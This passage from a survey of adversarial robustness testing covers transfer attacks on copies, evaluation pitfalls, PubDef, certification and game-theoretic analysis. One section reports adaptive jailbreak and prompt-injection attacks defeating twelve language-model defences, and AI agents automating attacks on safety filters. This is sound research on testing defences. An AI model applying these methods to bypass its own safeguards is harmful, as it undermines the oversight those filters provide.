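| The other Inception v3 | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The direct attack does far better than the four copy attacks against the ordinary network, as expected, but worse than all four against the adversarially trained network.

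Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which is a low loss on images altered by the one-step attack. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending its loss sharply close to each image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. The second option is easier, and training led to it. The average cosine between the one-step alteration and one made in many steps was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so it hadn't vanished.

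The attacks made on copies avoided this problem because the copies don't have the same sharp curvature. Once Tramèr and colleagues knew the cause, they also repaired the direct attack. They used half the budget for a random step, which takes the image out of the sharply curved region, and calculated the gradient from there. This raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to 58.3%, so for this network a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient. The repaired attack was much stronger than the copy attacks, as a direct attack should be.

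This sign shows that a test is flawed, but a test can also be flawed without it. If Tramèr and colleagues had used only copies so poor that examples made on them didn't fool the network, the original direct attack would have succeeded more often, and the comparison wouldn't have revealed the flaw.

### Other warning signs

Carlini and colleagues recommend several other checks. Each of these results means that the attack needs more work:

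- A repeated attack does worse than a single step.
- The attack succeeds less often when the budget grows. A larger budget still permits all the smaller changes, so this can't be true of the best attack. Carlini found an example in DEEPSEC, where attacks on handwritten digits worked less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2.
- The target does better than guessing at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey.
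- Random noise, or an attack that uses only the target's outputs, fools the target on many images that PGD couldn't alter successfully.
- Doubling the number of steps fools the target on more images.
- The attack still fails after the tester removes the defence, or fixes its random choices.

Errors in the attack's code can also produce some of these signs. Carlini examined four of DEEPSEC's attacks and one of its defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. DEEPSEC's version of FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time on handwritten digits, while his own version reached 66% on the same model.

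An evaluation that shows none of these signs may still overstate robustness. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass it.

### Thirteen defences and a standard test

By 2020, researchers who proposed defences knew that they should adapt their attacks to the defence, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. The inventors of each defence had attempted adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past them all. Some of their methods worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

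In the same year, Croce and Hein published a partial answer, AutoAttack. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a method that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs no gradients. It counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is now the standard test of the RobustBench leaderboard.

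AutoAttack leaves the user nothing to tune, which prevents many careless mistakes and makes models easier to compare. But it is a fixed set of attacks that isn't adapted to the defence being tested. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. A leaderboard figure is therefore still only an upper bound on robustness, though a much tighter one than most developers' own tests give.

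### Language-model defences in 2025

Language models are vulnerable to two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them while doing a task for someone else. Developers have mostly tested defences against both with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose search methods that were given little computation.

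Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve such defences against attackers who could adapt and had plenty of computing power. Three of their four kinds of attack were automated: a gradient-based search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests variations. All three repeatedly generate candidates, score them and improve on the best. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, and checked all the successes by hand because automatic graders can be fooled.

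| Defence | How it works | Result of an automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Success in every case tested |
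| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best.

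Knowing the design also helped the attacker against MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the paper and the code.

On a selected subset of tasks, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a single expert would beat the search. But a tester who ran only the search would have counted the remaining 31% as safe.

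These attackers tested their attempts on the defended system itself or on the models inside it, so poor copies can't explain why the original figures were wrong. The original testers had used attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

### Automating the attacker

Few people re-test old defences, partly because it is slow work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. To test whether language models could do this analysis, they selected 211 varied papers with public code. They could not get most of the code to run even after a few hours of effort, and could reproduce only 46.

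The benchmark contains 51 implementations of these defences and 24 simplified ones used as course exercises. An AI agent receives the paper and the code and has to produce images that fool the defence. The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real implementations. An ensemble of agents later broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Those agents date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The gap between exercises and real implementations matters more for judging the method, since an agent that does well on exercises may still test real defences poorly.

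*Claudini* (2026) automates a different step, designing the attack method. It gives an agent more than 30 published methods for attacking language models, along with their results, and asks it to write a better one. The agent writes a method, runs it within a fixed computing budget, checks the score and tries again, about 100 times.

In one experiment, the agent developed its methods on three ordinary models, using an artificial task in which the attack had to make the model produce random strings. Its best method was then applied directly to MetaSecAlign, which had not been used in development, and succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best earlier automated method succeeded on 82% after tuning. The attack still used MetaSecAlign's own gradients, so only the method carried over from the other models. In another experiment, the agent practised on the target itself, an OpenAI safety filter,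 and raised the success rate on new harmful requests from 48% to 80%.

*Claudini* presents such a loop as an automated form of adaptive attack and proposes it as the minimum standard for testing defences. This partly undercuts the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. But the method that beat MetaSecAlign was a stronger general attack that nobody had tailored to that defence. Most of the agent's progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and it did much worse without the library. If a defence fails in a new way, a person may still have to work out why.

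*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) argues that small or old collections of attacks miss weaknesses that only newer methods expose. To address this, it automatically turns papers about new attacks into working code. The strongest of the rebuilt attacks succeeded over 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models. This kind of automation keeps a fixed test up to date without adapting it to any one defence.

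### A procedure for testing

For an image classifier, the advice above and the earlier findings about copies lead to the following procedure:

1. Attack the target directly. Use at least two loss functions and ten random starts, and double the number of steps until this stops helping. Add an attack that needs no gradients.
2. Retrain the target's full recipe with several new random seeds, and attack each of these copies.
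3. Train more copies on the target's answers, with more queries each time.
4. At every number of queries, train some copies with the defence and some without it. Save each copy at several points during training, because an unfinished copy may give better attacks.
5. Attack the copies one at a time and in combination, using the whole perturbation budget, and submit the results to the target.
6. For each test image, record which attacks fooled the target.
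7. Plot the target's accuracy under each copy attack against the copy's fidelity.

The imaginary CIFAR-10 attacker in the earlier threat-model statement could train about 15 copies and send 10,000 queries. A tester could use three copies for step 2 and split the other twelve evenly among budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, with two defended and two undefended copies at each budget. The direct attack in step 1 is outside that threat model, but the tester needs it to check the other attacks and should report it separately.

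Testers need several copies of each kind because results vary by chance. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A single run could easily have given 26% or 39%.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) set a precedent for step 3 by testing nine defences against increasingly strong attackers who lacked their weights. Plotting the target's accuracy against the copies' fidelity shows whether the copies were good enough. Suppose the target has 80% accuracy on adversarial examples made on copies with 70% fidelity, 74% at 80% fidelity, and 66% at 90% fidelity. Accuracy is falling faster as the copies improve, so the tester has no grounds for claiming 66%. If accuracy had levelled off at 74%, claiming that figure would be more credible, though a new kind of copy could still lower it.

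The tester should measure fidelity on altered images as well as ordinary ones, and plot defended and undefended copies separately, since attacks made on two copies with the same fidelity can differ greatly in how well they work. The direct attack belongs at the right-hand edge of the plot, where fidelity is 100%. If its point is higher than the copies' points, the direct attack is faulty.

### Counting the worst case for each input

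Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks the tester has run on $n$ images, some directly and some through copies. There are three ways to combine the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i] \;\leq\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]$$

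The left-hand figure is the share of images on which every attack fails. The middle one is the accuracy under the single most successful attack, and the right-hand one is the average that DEEPSEC used. All three are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and the left-hand one is the closest to it.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, and the target gets 100 of them wrong without an attack. Of the other 900, the direct attack fools it on 300 and the copy attacks together fool it on 250, with 150 images in both groups.

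| What happens to the image | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 100 |
| Fooled by the direct attack only | 150 |
| Fooled by copy attacks only | 100 |
| Fooled by both | 150 |
| Never fooled | 500 |

The direct attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, and the copy attacks alone give 65%. Their average is 62.5%. But the target has failed on $100 + 300 + 250 - 150 = 500$ images, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%. (With 1,000 images, sampling error adds about 3 points either way.)

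In this example, the totals don't show a problem, because the direct attack did better than the copy attacks overall. The table shows that the direct attack missed 100 of the 400 images on which the target can be fooled. Carlini and colleagues advise examining these images to see what they have in common and why the direct attack failed. They also say that the most successful single attack often comes very close to the per-image count, so a gap of 10 points is a reason for suspicion.

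The count per image estimates worst-case risk. It overstates copy risk if the attacker may submit only one version of each image. In that case, before seeing the target's outputs, the tester should fix a rule for choosing which version to submit, and then report the accuracy under that rule.

### Certified robustness

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on a model's robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change to a particular image within the budget alters the target's answer. Since copy risk can't exceed worst-case risk, the proof also covers every copy attack on that image within the same budget, including attacks made on copies that nobody has built.

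For a linear classifier, the proof is a short calculation. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score $g(x)$ by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The classifier described at the start had 3,072 weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, so a budget of 0.03 can lower the score by at most 0.92. If the boundary is at zero, no permitted change can move an image that scores above 0.92 across it.

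For a neural network, a verifier can work out the range of values each neuron might take, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, the verifier certifies the image. The ranges are usually too wide, because this method ignores the links between neurons. If two neurons both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but calculating with the two ranges separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The verifier may therefore fail to certify an image that is safe. Exact methods avoid this, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such methods were often computationally intractable even for networks of modest size.

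Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and others developed in 2019, works for large networks by changing the classifier. The developer adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy version, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, the answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

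$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the distance is 0.64. (The developer has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.)

If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes, the certificate covers changes of only about 3/255 each. The usual budget allows 8/255, which gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

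Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where possible, but in 2019 they found that the best unproven defences often appeared orders of magnitude more robust than the certified ones. They also note that a certificate applies only to the images that someone has checked. It also doesn't cover changes outside the stated budget, such as a rotation.

A tester can still combine the two kinds of evidence. If a verifier certified 350 of the 1,000 images in the example as correctly classified and safe, the true robust accuracy on that set would lie between 35% and 50%, and only the other 150 images on which the attack failed would remain in doubt. This relies on the verifier being right. *Auto-ART* reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark found bugs in three established verifiers, so testers should also attack the images that a verifier has certified. A single successful attack would expose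 a mistake in the proof or the software.

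## Is it more realistic to assume a weaker attacker?

Testing a model against the attacker's best copy takes a lot of work, and models that do well in such tests are usually less accurate on unaltered images. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) think these drawbacks are too great for protection against an attacker who may not exist.

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that a developer can stop many attacks without changing the model. Keeping the weights secret prevents a direct attack. Returning only labels, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious patterns all make it harder to learn from the model's outputs. Training a private copy takes data, money and expertise, and attackers will often have an easier way to get what they want. A developer who prepares for the strongest attacker also makes the model worse for every honest user. They conclude that training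 should deal only with the attacks that these other measures can't stop.

### An attacker with only public models

The main remaining attack is computed on a public model, because the attacker contacts the target only to submit the result and the developer has no earlier activity to detect. In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), Sitawarin and colleagues call this threat model "transfer attack with public models". The attacker has full access to every public model for the same task and can submit one or more altered images, but can't train or fine-tune a network or use the target's answers to improve the attack. In a summary of the paper, they describe this threat model as "weaker" than the usual ones, but expect the attack to be the most common in practice because it requires the fewest resources.

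Their defence, PubDef, works as follows:

1. Sort the public models by how their developers trained them: ordinarily, adversarially with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget, or to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur.
2. Choose one model from each group. (For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet there are only three groups, because public models trained with an $\ell_2$ budget are hard to find.)
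3. Run PGD on each chosen model to make altered versions of the training images, and store them.
4. Train a new network on the ordinary images and the stored ones, all with their correct labels.

The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x'_i), y)\Big]$$

where $x'_i$ is the image altered on the $i$-th public model and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the altered images don't depend on $\theta$, so the developer has to make them only once. By the authors' estimate, 50 epochs of PubDef cost as much as 26 epochs of adversarial training, including the time to make the altered images.

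### The 264 attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 264 attacks, made by running 11 attack algorithms on each of 24 public models. Half of the public models were robustly trained, so the test avoids the common mistake of using only undefended copies. The last column gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack.

| Data set | Training of the target | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, most successful attack |
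|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

(Another version of the ImageNet network, with a different rule for weighting the attacks, had 62.3% accuracy under attack.)

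PubDef does better than adversarial training in both columns on all three data sets. It also generalises well to attacks it wasn't trained on. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on only four of the 264 attacks, but its accuracy under the worst of all 264 was 1.7 points lower than under the worst of those four. On ImageNet the difference was 7.6 points. Combining four public models into one attack didn't help the attacker.

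These figures assume a single attack for all images, though, and the threat model allows more than one submission. An attacker who tried several attacks on each image would probably do better.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Running PGD on the PubDef network itself reduces its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this and say the defence is suitable only where the weights can stay secret.

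They also tried the Square attack, a random search guided by the target's scores. To resist it, they added a defence by other researchers that introduces random noise. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with no noise and with the stronger of two noise levels.

| Target | Unaltered images | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
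| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef is slightly more robust than adversarial training, but its accuracy lead on unaltered images shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. The defence therefore keeps accuracy nearly intact only if something other than noise stops repeated queries without lowering it.

Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-financed attacker could train a private copy and might bypass the defence, but they don't measure this. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which they left one group of public models out of the training:

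| Group left out of training | Accuracy under the most successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary | 83.4% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 60.1% |
| Corruption-robust | 56.9% |

The most successful attack always came from the missing group. In two of the four cases, PubDef did worse than adversarial training, which scored 68.8%. PubDef's robustness depends on the developer anticipating what kind of copy the attacker will use.

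*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives a general reason for this. If the attacker's method doesn't depend on the target, it produces a fixed distribution of altered images, and the developer can collect samples and train on them. The developer then has a large advantage because the attacker has, in effect, moved first. PubDef has this advantage over attacks on existing public models, but loses it if an attacker studies the defence and then trains a new copy.

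### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small for anyone to notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch instead of slightly altering a randomly chosen one.

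This criticism applies to PubDef's threat model as much as to the best-copy assumption, since both limit the attacker to small changes. Real attackers may know less than researchers assume, but they have much more freedom in what they submit. Assuming less knowledge while keeping the limit on changes makes the attacker weaker, but not necessarily more realistic.

The evidence about what attackers know favours Sitawarin and colleagues. For their 2023 paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients", Giovanni Apruzzese and others worked with industry and couldn't identify a single real attacker who did, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a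 break-in. Outsiders can't read such a detector's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper considers the most practical attack to be simple changes made blindly, without any model.

Reports of real-world attacks can also be misleading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants.

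However, a spammer whose message gets through has no reason to publish the method, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, instead of using a gradient to guide the same search.

There is also at least one well-known case of copying. In 2019, security researchers collected the scores that Proofpoint's email filter wrote into message headers, trained a copy on them and used it to work out how to write emails that would score better (listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634). This was research and not a criminal attack, but it needed only information that the filter gave to anyone who received email through it.

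### Copies of commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested how well a weaker attacker would do against four commercial image-recognition services. They trained small copies on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, some starting from a public network. They didn't know the services' architectures or training data, and they made the altered images without querying the services. For each task, they tried 180 combinations of copy and attack on 200 original photographs.

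| Service | Average failure rate, ResNet copies | Failure rate, random noise that fooled a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

A failure here means that the service returned no suitable label with enough confidence. Mao and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the services, because they had to decide by hand which labels counted as suitable.

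The averages in the middle column are for an attacker who picks a method at random. Picking a better method makes a large difference. Their regression for VGG, another type of copy, implies a failure rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS when the attacker uses FGSM on the 16-layer version.

The last column comes from an attack that uses no gradients. The attacker raises or lowers every pixel value by 0.1 at random, checks whether the result fools the copy, and tries again up to 1,000 times. Changes of 0.1 are large, so some of the resulting errors may be due to noise alone. Still, the attack did better than the average gradient attack on all four services.

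These results partly support each side. Most attacks on an unknown commercial system failed, as those who argue for a weaker attacker would expect. But training a copy took only a few thousand photographs and no special access, so a threat model in which the attacker can't train anything is hard to justify.

Some published attacks also look stronger than they are. *TransferBench* (2025) finds that earlier tests of attacks that combine several copies were systematically biased, partly because they neglected robust targets. Unrealistic tests can therefore overstate or understate an attack's strength.

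### What secrecy is worth

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the attacker being weak could try to hide whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used their measurements of 181 models to calculate how much this helps.

In the simultaneous game, the developer deploys a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended copy without knowing what the developer chose. In the disclosed game, the attacker learns the developer's choice before choosing. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be high, while the developer wants it to be low. The table gives this error rate on ImageNet under an attack called VNI-FGSM.

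| | Developer deploys an undefended model | Developer deploys a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended copy | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker uses a defended copy | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the developer always deploys the defended model, the attacker uses a defended copy and gets 36.41%. Against that copy, the developer would do better with the undefended model, at 34.84%. But if they always deployed that one, the attacker would switch copies and get 58.16%. The best strategy is therefore to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the attacker no better off with either copy. If $q$ is the probability of deploying the undefended model, this means

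$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

which simplifies to $29.72q = 6.40$, so $q = 0.2153$. The developer deploys the undefended model 21.53% of the time, and the error rate is $36.41 - 1.57 \times 0.2153 = 36.07\%$. The same reasoning for the attacker gives an undefended copy 5.28% of the time.

In the disclosed game the developer must commit to one model, and the better choice is the defended one, with an error rate of 36.41%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about one image in 300. This difference is very small for a test on 5,000 images, where sampling alone can move a single model's error rate by about 1.3 points either way.

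Even this small gain doesn't come from robustness. Without an attack, the undefended models get 24.22% of images wrong on average, and the defended ones 28.34%. Subtracting these errors leaves the ones that the attack adds:

| | Added to an undefended model | Added to a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended copy | 33.94 points | 1.67 points |
| Attacker uses a defended copy | 10.62 points | 8.07 points |

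The attack does less damage to the defended model whichever copy the attacker uses. A developer who cared only about the errors the attack adds would therefore always deploy the defended model and would gain nothing by hiding that choice. In the original game, the developer benefits from occasionally deploying the undefended model only because that model makes fewer ordinary mistakes.

The developer doesn't need to hide the strategy either. If they publish the 21.53% probability and keep only the outcome of each draw secret, the error rate is still 36.07%, because the calculation already lets the attacker choose the best copy for that probability. Fenaux and colleagues get a worse result for disclosure because their disclosed game doesn't let the developer announce a probability. Keeping a random draw secret fits Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the developer makes a new draw for each image.

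The other attacks give similar results. Across nine attacks and two data sets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. If the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy helps by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues consider the damage from disclosure non-trivial, given how little the attacker learns from it. They suggest that mixing several different defences might make secrecy more valuable, but they haven't tested this.

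An attacker's ignorance can make a much bigger difference. If the attacker never thinks of using a defended copy, the error rate is 4.22 points lower on ImageNet and 12.58 points lower on CIFAR-10. But the developer can't keep attackers ignorant, and the advantage of defended copies is now public knowledge.

### The reply from the best-copy side

The strongest reply is that a defence that relies on this assumption can fail completely if the assumption is wrong. An attacker who obtains the weights of the PubDef network can reduce its accuracy from 88.6% to zero, whereas adversarially trained networks usually keep a good part of their accuracy under direct attack. The developer may not notice that the weights have leaked, and limits on queries won't stop an attacker who has them, because that attacker no longer needs to send queries.

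Attacks on public models will also improve. Ensemble adversarial training, a 2017 defence that also trained on alterations made on other networks, looked robust until better ways of attacking copies appeared. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with many of the newer methods, so the evidence for it is stronger, but that evidence can't cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

The private copy is the more immediate problem, because PubDef's code and the standard data sets are public. An attacker could train a second PubDef network with different random numbers and run PGD on it. This would take about half as much compute as adversarial training, and testers should try this copy first. PGD defeats PubDef completely when given the weights, so it would find plenty of adversarial examples on the second network, but we don't know how many would transfer to the original. Until someone runs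 this experiment, we can't infer much from the 88.6% about how well PubDef would resist an attacker who can train a network.

A lack of expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle for attackers, because AI agents can now devise attacks on language models that outperform the published ones. In 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues could reasonably assume that few attackers had the skills to build a strong attack, but this may not remain true for the lifetime of a model deployed today.

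These replies don't remove the extra errors that honest users get from the more robust model. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network in the PubDef comparison got 37.0% of unaltered images wrong, against 21.4% for PubDef. A developer can accept the best-copy test as the right measure of robustness and still decide that the less robust model is the better product. They should then say which attackers it can't withstand.

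### Matching the assumption to the deployment

The choice depends mainly on what an attacker can get hold of, and on what a failed attempt costs them.

| Deployment | What the attacker can probably get | Suitable assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector inside a company's network | No weights and few or no answers | Public models and blind changes |
| Face recognition at a guarded entrance | Public models, and perhaps one attempt | Public models, with realistic disguises |
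| Online image-recognition service | Many answers, possibly through several accounts | Copies trained on the target's answers |
| Email filter | Answers to emails sent to the attacker's own account | Copies trained on the answers, with no small budget |
| Model installed on a phone or in a car | The weights, through reverse engineering | Direct attack |
| Model with published weights | The weights | Direct attack |

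Sitawarin and colleagues recommend their threat model for security-sensitive tasks in which the developer catches the attacker as soon as an attempt fails. Their examples are authentication and malware detection. Authentication at a guarded entrance fits this description well, but malware detection fits only if the detector runs solely on the defender's servers. If it is part of a product that anyone can buy, attackers can install it on their own machines and test as many files as they like without anyone finding out.

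## Can any defence hold against an attacker with comparable resources?

An attacker who has the developer's data, training recipe and computing budget can train a model as good as the target. Experiments can't settle whether any defence could hold against such an attacker, because some attacks and defences will always be untried. A few theoretical results cover all possible attacks and defences, but only for precisely defined tasks.

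Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that the answer depends on the task. Some tasks have a defence that holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Other tasks have an attack that beats every defender up to a certain size, including some with more resources than the attacker.

### The task and the two players

A task in this theory has a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary inputs and a rule $h$ that gives each input its correct label. At the start, the pair $(\mathcal{D}, h)$ is drawn at random from a collection that both players know. They don't know which pair was drawn and can learn about it only from labelled examples. Without this random choice, a defender could have the right answers built in.

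Each player is a circuit of simple logic gates. The number of gates is the circuit's size and roughly corresponds to running time. A circuit can carry out any calculation on inputs of a fixed length, so the results hold for every architecture and training method. The attacker may use at most $S_A$ gates and the defender at most $S_B$.

The attacker may submit any inputs that look like ordinary data, with no perturbation budget. To test whether they do, a coin flip decides whether a circuit is shown an ordinary batch or one from the attacker, and the circuit guesses which it is. If it guesses correctly with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \gamma$, its advantage is $\gamma$. The batches are indistinguishable for circuits of a given size if no circuit of that size has more than a small advantage, though a larger circuit may still tell them apart.

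### Defences, transferable attacks and watermarks

To build an adversarial defence, the defender trains a model $f$ and gives the attacker full access to it. The attacker replies with a batch of inputs, and the defender may raise an alarm. The defence has to meet three conditions, each with a stated probability:

- Correctness: $f$ gets at most a share $\epsilon$ of ordinary inputs wrong.
- Completeness: the defender doesn't raise the alarm on an ordinary batch.
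- Soundness: whatever the attacker does with $S_A$ gates, either $f$ gets at most $7\epsilon$ of the batch wrong or the defender raises the alarm.

Completeness rules out a defender who rejects everything. But the defender may reject an attack without working out the right labels, which makes this goal easier to achieve than high robust accuracy.

In a transferable attack, the attacker submits a batch of inputs without seeing any defender's model. The attack works if every defender of size $S_B$ gets more than $2\epsilon$ of the batch wrong and can't distinguish the batch from an ordinary one. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the error rate only has to exceed 2%. The attacker can train a copy and look for adversarial examples on it, as in any copy attack, but the resulting batch has to work against every possible defender of that size.

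The theorem also involves watermarks, which developers use to prove that someone has stolen their model. The owner trains a model with hidden weaknesses and keeps a set of queries that exploit them. A thief with limited resources will answer these queries incorrectly without noticing that they are a test. Someone who trains their own model with as much computation as the owner used can answer them correctly.

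### At least one of the three exists

Głuch and colleagues prove that every task that a circuit of size about $\sqrt{S}$ can learn has at least one of the following (leaving out logarithmic factors):

| What exists | Size of the player who builds it | Opponents it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | $S$ | Anyone smaller than about $\sqrt{S}$ |
| Adversarial defence | About $S$ | Attackers smaller than about $\sqrt{S}$ |
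| Transferable attack | $S$ | Defenders of size $S$ |

The proof sets up a game between all attackers and all defenders of size $s$, which is about $\sqrt{S}$:

1. Each attacker produces a model and a batch of queries. Each defender answers the queries and decides whether to raise the alarm.
2. The defender scores points for answering the attacker's batch well or raising the alarm on it, and for answering an ordinary batch well without an alarm.
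3. Each side has a best strategy, which chooses among circuits at random. If both use theirs, the defender gets a fixed average score, the value of the game.
4. If the value is at least 19/24, there is an adversarial defence. The defender trains a model and compares its answers with those of the best defending strategy. They raise the alarm if the two disagree too often or the strategy itself signals an attack.
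5. If the value is lower, the attacker's best strategy fools every small defender. If some circuit of size $S$ can still answer its queries well, the strategy is a watermark. If none can, it is a transferable attack.

The square arises because a nearly optimal strategy needs only about $s \log s$ different circuits, and a single circuit containing all of them has roughly $s^2$ gates.

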